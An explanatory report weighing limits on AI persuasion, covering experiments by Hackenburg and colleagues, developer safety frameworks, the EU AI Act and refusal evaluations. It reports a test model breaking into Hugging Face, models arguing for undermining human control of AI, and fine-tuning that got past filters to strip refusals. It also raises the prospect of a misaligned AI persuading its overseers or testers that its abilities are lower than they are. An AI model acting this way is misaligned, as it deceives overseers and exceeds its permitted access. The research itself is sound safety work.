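# Whether limiting AI persuasion is worth its cost

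## What a limit on AI persuasion is and how to weigh it

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence systems, mostly chatbots, to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. The strongest systems now shift opinions in text conversation more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers do, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Developers and lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to limit this ability, and some already do in part. A persuasion limit is any measure that makes an AI system less able, less willing or less available to persuade. People who want limits worry that propagandists and fraudsters will use the ability, and that AI systems pursuing goals nobody gave them will talk people into helping. Opponents argue that the same ability helps teachers, doctors and campaigners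 without money.

### Explanation, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for a letter urging a hesitant parent to vaccinate her child. The chatbot could explain how a vaccine prepares the immune system, which side effects doctors see and how often, and leave the decision to the parent. Explanation is communication that aims to help someone understand something. The chatbot could also persuade, which means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. It would use evidence to answer the worry the parent raised at her last appointment, and ask her to book a date. Or it could manipulate her by making up a story about a child at the local nursery who died last month. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment instead of giving them reasons they can inspect.

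Manipulation is one form of persuasion. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish it from rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client's body.

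Persuasion is also hard to separate from explanation. *A New Dialectical Theory of Explanation* defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding, while Hahn and Tešić, in *Argument and Explanation*, say that arguments serve to support claims and change beliefs. The philosopher Douglas Walton, quoted in *Argument and Explanation in Mathematics*, distinguishes the two by what the hearer already accepts. An argument aims to win acceptance for something doubtful, while an explanation makes sense of something the hearer already accepts. On his view, the same paragraph about the immune system is an explanation for a parent who trusts vaccines and an argument for one who does not. *Argument and Explanation in Mathematics* expresses doubt that this covers every case, and Gascón (2023), in *After the difference between argument and explanation*, criticises the usual criteria. The distinction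 is hard for developers to apply because a filter can check the text but not what its reader already accepts.

Some health communicators would turn down the nurse's brief. *Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) says experts should inform and not persuade. The Communication Initiative summarizes its aim as helping people understand what scientists know about COVID-19 and decide for themselves.

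Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) tests the main candidates against cases. If manipulation is influence that escapes notice, it excludes nagging and guilt trips, which their targets notice. If it is trickery, it excludes peer pressure, which can be truthful. The nurse's letter, for example, might accurately warn that other parents will disapprove. If it is any influence that does not go through reason, it includes graphic warnings about smoking, which are not obviously manipulative. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen concludes that manipulation has no clear boundary.

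True statements also raise this problem. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. The surgeon has to use one figure or put one first, and so does anyone who writes about side effects. A ban on deception would cover the invented nursery death but not these cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on harmful manipulation but also covers persuasion that some would consider neutral or beneficial, because the two are difficult to separate.

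Harm also doesn't exactly follow the border between honest persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that honest reasons can lead someone to feed a child a nutritious meal that the child is allergic to. Conversely, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counts even a failed attempt at manipulation as a harm in itself, because it disregards the person's capacity to deliberate.

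### How researchers measure persuasion

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with a common design. In their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each person to chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that kept to a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards everyone rated the stance again.

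Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them at the end comes from the conversations, not from who chose to have them. Because the control group also chats with an AI, the comparison removes any change caused by answering a question twice or by talking to a machine. If the group the AI tried to persuade averages 62 at the end and the control group averages 50, the persuasive effect is 12 points.

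An average shift of 12 points doesn't show how many votes would change. It could come from everybody moving 12 points or from one person in five moving 60, and someone who goes from 20 to 32 still opposes the policy. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers had paid people to take part in the conversation, which a campaign usually cannot do.

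The effect of AI persuasion on behaviour has to be measured separately from its effect on attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recorded both attitudes and signatures on real petitions. In their second experiment, a conversation with AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, so AI can certainly move people to act. But the set-ups that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gathered most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Instructing the AI to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for collecting signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures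 came mostly from people who already did. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and these researchers say that higher-stakes behaviours, including vaccination, still need testing. The nurse therefore cannot use these results to estimate how many parents would book.

The scale also doesn't measure honesty. In the policy experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart. A 12-point shift may therefore be a benefit or a harm, depending on what the persuader said and for what purpose.

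### The kinds of limit

A developer can make a model refuse certain requests, such as the vaccination letter or a thousand messages on behalf of a political party. This stops people who ask openly and give up easily, but a more patient user can ask for the best-supported facts about measles, then for a list of common parental worries, and write the letter themselves. Refusal also doesn't prevent a model from persuading people without being asked. El-Sayed and colleagues note that chatbots can persuade even if nobody designed them to, and cite a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him.

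Training a model to argue less addresses such cases. It targets the model's propensity (what it tends to do, whether or not it is asked) rather than its capability (what it is able to do). Developers would do this in post-training, the stage after a model's initial general training that shapes how it behaves. The model would then set out both sides without pushing for either.

The capability remains, however, and instructions can bring it out. Akbulut and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro argue for assigned positions with people in Britain, the United States and India. When they told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained at least one. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, the figure was 8.8%. Yet on public policy the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded.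 Training a model not to appeal to guilt or fear may therefore leave most of its influence in place.

Removing a model's ability to persuade would reach furthest, since the model could then not persuade anyone for a fraudster or on its own account. This would be difficult because persuasion may depend on abilities that teaching also requires. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims that persuaders made in each conversation, a measure known as claim density. Across 13 experimental conditions, covering both human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. This association does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. If that explanation is roughly right, though, developers would have to weaken a model's command of relevant facts or its skill in fitting them to a question.

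Caps on length or speed don't reduce an AI's knowledge, but they slow its delivery. In a later study, Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to about 50 words a message with a delay of about 90 seconds, which is roughly a debater's pace. The AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and its lead over champion debaters who had trained against it disappeared. A cap works whether or not anyone asked for persuasion. But the capped AI was still as persuasive as very good human persuaders, and a propagandist could run ten thousand slow conversations at once. The cap also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100.

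The last option is to leave the model unchanged and restrict access to, for instance, verified customers or the developer's own staff. This keeps outsiders away, but it does not stop an approved customer who lies about their purpose, and a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) would still talk to the staff who oversee it. Access rules also give power to whoever sets them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could bias public contests by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Developers also cannot enforce such rules on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain.

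### The test

Let H be the harm from the persuasion that AI adds to what humans already supply, and s the share of H that a limit prevents. Let V be the value of the helpful persuasion that AI adds, and c the share of V that the limit removes. The limit is worth it when

s × H > c × V

All four quantities depend on what would have happened otherwise. If a party would have hired forty writers to spread the same falsehoods, H should include only the extra reach or force that AI adds. If the nurse would have written an equally good letter herself, the chatbot's version adds only the time she saves to V. s has to allow for people who go to another model after a refusal. Hackenburg and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the hope that AI will leave citizens better informed, which depends on how accurate AI is compared with the advocacy it displaces. Some models in their studies were more accurate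 than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

The inequality is equivalent to s/c > V/H. A selective limit, with a large s and a small c, can therefore pass even if AI persuasion does more good than harm overall. A blunt limit, which removes equal shares of the good and the harm, passes only if H is larger than V.

A hypothetical example shows how much the kind of limit matters. In one country, AI-written scams and fabricated campaigns cause £100 million of harm a year beyond what humans would have caused without AI, and helpful AI persuasion is worth £80 million. One proposal would have models refuse to impersonate real people or invent events. Another would remove their ability to persuade, which would prevent more harm, though half of the harm would move to foreign models.

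| Limit | s | c | Harm prevented (£m) | Value lost (£m) | Net (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow refusal | 0.30 | 0.05 | 30 | 4 | +26 |
| Removing the capability | 0.50 | 0.80 | 50 | 64 | −14 |

If the harm doubles to £200 million, removal passes the test, because it prevents £100 million of harm and loses £64 million of value, a net gain of £36 million. But the narrow refusal now gains £56 million. Going from refusal to removal would prevent another £40 million of harm and cost another £60 million of value, so refusal is the better choice even though removal looks worthwhile on its own. Removal is better than refusal only if H exceeds £300 million.

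A limit on AI persuasion could both lower and raise the risk of catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe alone can't show whether the limit is worthwhile. The limit might make it less likely that a misaligned system talks its overseers into giving it more freedom, a benefit counted in s × H. But it might also weaken debate, a method of oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less able judge, and that loss is counted in c × V. If the limit lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 in the first way and raises it by 2 in 10,000 in the second, it increases the risk overall, and the case against it is stronger the worse the catastrophe would be.

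### The case for limits as premises

The argument for limiting AI persuasion comes down to five claims:

1. AI adds much persuasion to what people would meet anyway.
2. That addition does serious harm.
3. Limits would prevent a large part of the harm.
4. Little of value is lost.
5. No cheaper measure would do.

Premises 1 and 2 together amount to the claim that H is large. Premise 3 is that s is large, and premise 4 is that c × V is small. Premise 5 addresses the situation in the doubled-harm example, where a limit passes the test but a narrower limit does better.

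Premise 1 is less secure than the experiments might suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues note that for mass influence, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is, and that platforms can stop AI persuaders from reaching their targets. Premise 1 also makes premise 4 harder to defend, since the more persuasion AI adds, the more of it is likely to be useful. Someone who holds both has to show either that the added persuasion serves mostly harmful ends or that a limit can distinguish harmful uses from useful ones. Premise 4 could fail for a limit that removes the capability but hold for a ban on inventing dead children.

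## Limits that developers and laws already set

Most limits in force today restrict what people may ask an AI to do, or what they may do with its answers, rather than removing the model's ability to persuade. Developers disagree about whether they should also test how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It planned to rate each model on each risk, before and after adding safeguards, and to release it only if every rating after safeguards was medium or below.

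The levels for persuasion compared the model's output with human work:

- low: as persuasive as a low-quality article;
- medium: as persuasive as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a typical person;
- high: as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections;
- critical: able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

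OpenAI was concerned that a model could persuade people too cheaply. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as talking to voters one at a time, but a model could provide persuasion up to its own level of ability at almost no cost.

Today's strongest models would probably score above medium in conversation, since they out-persuade champion debaters. It is harder to say whether they would score high, because the experiments did not compare them with national political leaders. Under the 2023 rule, a model rated high could not have been released unless safeguards lowered its rating.

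OpenAI removed the category on 15 April 2025. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: tests can follow the capability closely;
- severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
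- net new: nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI stated that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria, but did not discuss each criterion. Several could exclude such risks. A rigged election may kill nobody and have no obvious financial cost, so it fits poorly into a definition of severity based on deaths and financial damage. Propaganda also existed long before 2021, so much of it would not count as net new.

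Persuasion is also missing from the new list of "research categories", which covers risks that OpenAI studies but does not yet track. In 2023 OpenAI placed its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access) under persuasion. Both still appear in the 2025 research categories, which include models that deceive people to undermine safeguards and models that carry out long attacks, using social engineering where necessary. OpenAI therefore still studies some ways a misaligned system might deceive people, but its framework no longer covers mass influence at all.

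### Rules on political use

OpenAI now relies on usage rules and checks after release to address persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including covert influence operations.

The restrictions on campaigning depend on the user's purpose, not the method. They may bar a candidate from requesting a thousand honest letters to voters, but they don't cover a company's request for a misleading vitamin advertisement. The investigations have a different weakness. OpenAI can't notice an influence operation until it produces something suspicious, and some people will have read the messages by then.

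*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes reactions to the change. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical attack. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and elsewhere, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion can be far more dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Her objection applies equally to the definition of severe harm, since a chatbot could do grave damage to many individuals, one at a time, without causing anything that looks like a catastrophe.

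In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found only one technical ground for leaving persuasion out of OpenAI's framework, which is that its harms are neither instantaneous nor irremediable. He objected that persuasion can be hard to undo, because people an AI has persuaded may see nothing to correct and may resist anyone who tries to correct them. An AI with a critical level of persuasive ability could even convince its testers that its ability was below that level.

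That is a good reason to watch for the critical level before a model reaches it. It describes current models less well, because their average effect on policy opinions mostly faded within five to ten months. But a temporary change of opinion can still matter, because a vote or a bank transfer stands even if the person later returns to their old opinion.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to two events. OpenAI had found that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*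 (2026) names the same two events. Both concern hacking, so neither gives OpenAI a particular reason to bring persuasion back into the framework.

The rewrite does not seem to have changed anything for persuasion so far. When OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical cyber level, *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework. The company does not appear to have published a replacement by the start of December.

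OpenAI has revised its Model Spec. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the version of 29 October 2026 has five core values, including honesty and human agency, and OpenAI wants its models to help users make their own decisions. This could make a model less likely to push people towards a view. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

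### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels", meaning abilities that could lead to severe harm if the developer took no precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result.

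If a model crosses the threshold, Google DeepMind has to prepare a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company's own governance body has to accept the safety case before general release. The safeguards could be refusals and monitoring, and the company does not have to make the model less persuasive.

Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had not reached the level. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) describes the results behind this judgment. Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models, but Google saw no evidence that it was better at it. The odds that a participant changed their beliefs were on average about double those for Gemini 2.5, but the study had too few data points to show that the difference was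 real.

Kowal and colleagues, who include researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro is more effective at persuasion as well as more willing to attempt it. Their results are consistent with this explanation but do not strongly support it. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, using more manipulative cues did not make the same model significantly more persuasive on public policy.

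These results also bear on OpenAI's choice, because if pre-release tests are this imprecise, a threshold may never trigger, however persuasive the model is. The imprecision comes partly from small samples, and academic experiments with more participants have measured differences of a few points. But no such experiment can measure whether a shift of a few points in opinion would lead to severe harm, so Google DeepMind will have to rely on judgment.

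### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems outright. It has applied since February 2025, to companies that sell or supply such a system and to those that use one, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three conditions must all hold:

- technique: the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
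- distortion: the aim or the effect is to impair people's ability to make an informed decision appreciably, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided;
- harm: the decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a deceptive technique.

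If the nurse's chatbot writes an accurate letter about vaccination that changes the parent's mind, the letter doesn't meet the technique condition, so it is lawful under Article 5 however well it works. If the chatbot invents the death at the nursery, the technique is deceptive and may well distort the parent's decision. But vaccinating the child is unlikely to count as a significant harm, so Article 5 probably doesn't apply. It could apply if someone used the same invented death to frighten parents away from vaccines and children fell ill.

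Ordinary persuasion therefore stays lawful, including most advertising, campaigning and fundraising. Under the Act's recitals, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The recitals also describe significant harm mainly as harm to physical health, psychological health or financial interests. A deceptive campaign that changes how people vote fits that description poorly.

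The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing political influence. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Signatories must assess four risks and keep them at an acceptable level: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It lists persuasion as one of the means, along with deception and personalised targeting, so truthful messages could also be covered.

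OpenAI's response suggests that the code leaves developers a lot of discretion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the code and a California law, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and mentions influence operations and election interference. The framework defines three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI therefore still has no level of persuasive ability at which it would hold a model back. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

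### Whether models refuse

Rules about use matter less if a model will argue for anything. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. Researchers can therefore include topics on which it would be unethical to experiment with people.

The model under test is told to persuade a user of some statement. A second AI model plays the user, who starts out disagreeing. They talk for three rounds. A third model labels whether each message tries to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the automatic labels matched their majority view 84% of the time.

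The test has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions (such as cake being better than pie), controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone condemns. The last category covers violence, human trafficking, mass murder, torture and the sexual assault of minors.

In the first round of tests, in 2025, every model argued for the harmless statements, and many argued for the most harmful ones. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 harmful topics. When Kowal and colleagues asked it directly for help with the same acts, it refused every time. OpenAI had evidently trained it not to help with crimes, but that training did not extend to persuading other people to commit them.

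In the February 2026 retest, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on almost none of the condemned topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all such requests, up from about 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rate was about 90% when it did little reasoning before answering and about 25% when it did a lot. The rate was 75% with a plainer instruction that did not mention a research study. These models are now about a year old, and Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini's rates rose and fell sharply between releases, so the figures are a poor guide to how Google's current models behave.

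The results for GPT and Claude show that a developer can get a model to refuse the worst requests. Such refusals block almost no useful persuasion, so they are worthwhile even if they prevent only a little harm. But they cover only a small part of what people worry about. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused just 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. The test also gives the model an explicit instruction, whereas a misaligned system might win someone's trust over weeks without any instruction.

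Retraining can also remove refusals. In their original study, Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's customisation service, using a method that got past the service's filters. The rate of attempted persuasion, which had ranged from 48% to 91% depending on the type of condemned act, rose to between 93% and 100%.

### Where these measures fit

| Measure | Kind of limit | What it leaves possible |
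|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules on campaigning and lobbying | Restricts uses | Political persuasion that OpenAI does not detect |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Aims to change propensity | Persuasion that instructions or retraining bring out |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Makes release conditional | Any persuasion that the safeguards let through |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Bans some products and uses | Honest persuasion, and deception without significant harm |
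| EU code of practice | Requires developers to assess and reduce risk | Whatever risk the developer can justify as acceptable |
| Refusals of extreme requests | Restricts requests | Persuasion on less extreme topics, or by a retrained model |

None of these measures requires a developer to build a less persuasive model. OpenAI's 2023 rule might have led the company to do so if refusals and monitoring had failed to lower a model's rating from high to medium, and weakening the model had been the only remaining way to release it.

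## How much more persuasive AI is than skilled people in a single conversation

AI could increase persuasion either by being better at it than the people who would otherwise do it, or by reaching more of the public for the same money. There is now strong evidence that AI is better at it, at least in text conversations between strangers. Most of its lead seems to come from how much it can write in a short time.

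### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They did not tell participants whether their conversation partner was a person or an AI. In the three experiments on political attitudes, they instructed the AI to persuade by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

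The researchers tried hard to find people who could compete with AI. They started with 132 laypeople recruited online, who earned £12 an hour and had no preparation. They then held a four-round tournament for 1,154 others and hired 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue for best, and earned £30 an hour for about eight hours of research. Finally, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. Half of the canvassers had held about 10,000 conversations or more in their careers.

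Each skilled group competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to AI.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
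| Tournament winners | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance. The table gives AI's lead over the coached debaters within their own experiment. Calculated the same way, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points, while the 4.6 figure comes from pooling three experiments.

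Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of 275 people, because an average could hide a few exceptional individuals. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 4.0 points below AI's average. Nobody held enough conversations to give a precise figure alone, so the method pulls each person's estimate towards the average for their group. Without that adjustment, a few people appeared to beat AI, but fewer than chance alone would produce.

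AI was also better at getting people to switch sides. Of those who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. This makes it less likely that AI led because the set-up favoured arguing with facts.

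The set-up did handicap the human persuaders in other ways. They could not paste in prepared text, type while waiting for a reply, or use their voice or face. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, so AI's lead may not extend to a nurse whom the parent has known for years. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than debaters.

### Raising money

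The fourth experiment tested behaviour, on a task that suited the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023 to raise money for the same charity by text, in competition with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each person being asked to donate had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it after the conversation.

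Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference is more certain, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

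Giving away part of a bonus that arrived minutes ago is easier than setting up a monthly payment. But the result answers the objection that people in the attitude experiments might have moved a slider to please a researcher without meaning it. The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation achieves, because giving people general information about an issue had led to few petition signatures.

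### What remains after months

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments re-rated their policies, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, leaving it with a lead of 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, people received a new £1 after four and a half months, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

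These figures don't show how quickly the effect fades in the first weeks, which matters most to a campaign before an election. In an earlier British experiment with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Repeated conversations might also sustain the change in opinion or increase it, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

### Why AI loses its lead at human speed

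Part of AI's advantage is that it writes more than people do, and faster. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each. AI wrote 294 words and started replying in less than a second. Over a typical conversation of six or seven exchanges, AI had room for about 37 fact-checkable claims.

The cap on message length and speed described earlier tested whether AI led because it produced more text in a given time. When its messages were as short and slow as the debaters', AI made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

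People exchanged about as many messages with either version, so shorter conversations don't explain the drop. Their ratings suggest that they mainly felt the loss of information. The scores for strong arguments and for learning each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while the scores for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much. People also found the slowed AI more like a human.

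Two further results suggest that AI's advantage comes from the information it provides. Claim density predicted persuasion better than word count did. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, there was no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

The number of claims doesn't explain everything, however. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of about five. The slowed AI made 12 but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better, or did something else that helped.

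It is also unclear why more claims would persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, or that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that matters to the reader. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it. A parent worried about a vaccine gains something if one of the facts answers her worry, but she hasn't reasoned much if she is swayed by the number of facts. The experiment also changed length and speed together. The slowed AI gave people a minute and a half to think of objections before its next message, so some of the drop may come from the pause rather than the missing claims.

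### What makes one model more persuasive than another

An earlier British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared AI models and methods with each other. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, and varied the model's size, training, instructions and how much information it had about the person.

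GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

Larger models were more persuasive, but by less than many people had feared. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size and differed only in post-training. That gain is more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would add, by the same estimate. Ordinary updates can therefore change how persuasive a model is, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

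The researchers also trained for persuasion, using 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the most promising. This added 2.3 points on average for the open-weight models, and the best result was a 51% gain. It added only about 0.6 points for commercial models. Training models to imitate the most successful past conversations didn't reliably help.

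The most effective of eight sets of instructions told the model to supply facts and evidence. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction. One was reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's own experience and listens at length.

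Personalization added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Some models received a person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and party. This only weakly supports the worry that AI will win people over by exploiting their personal information. But these were short conversations with strangers, and a chatbot that has talked to someone every day for a year would have far more information about them.

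### Persuasion against accuracy

The 2025 project also used an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, to check 466,769 of the models' claims. It rated 81% of them accurate. Claims were less accurate where the models were more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one.

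Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, nearly double the average.

False claims seem to be a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, a senior author of the study, says the false claims arise because a model that has to supply a very large number of facts runs out of good ones and starts using worse ones.

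If that is right, developers could make persuasive AI more honest without making it much weaker. In support of this, training on successful past conversations made the open-weight models' claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without making the models less persuasive. But honesty would bring a campaign no advantage, because the audience mostly can't tell whether the AI is being honest. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between their answers and the share of claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

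This makes the information result less encouraging. Persuading people with facts is probably better than persuading them with guilt or fear, if the facts are true. But people can only judge reasons properly if they can check them, and few people can check 37 claims in 14 minutes.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

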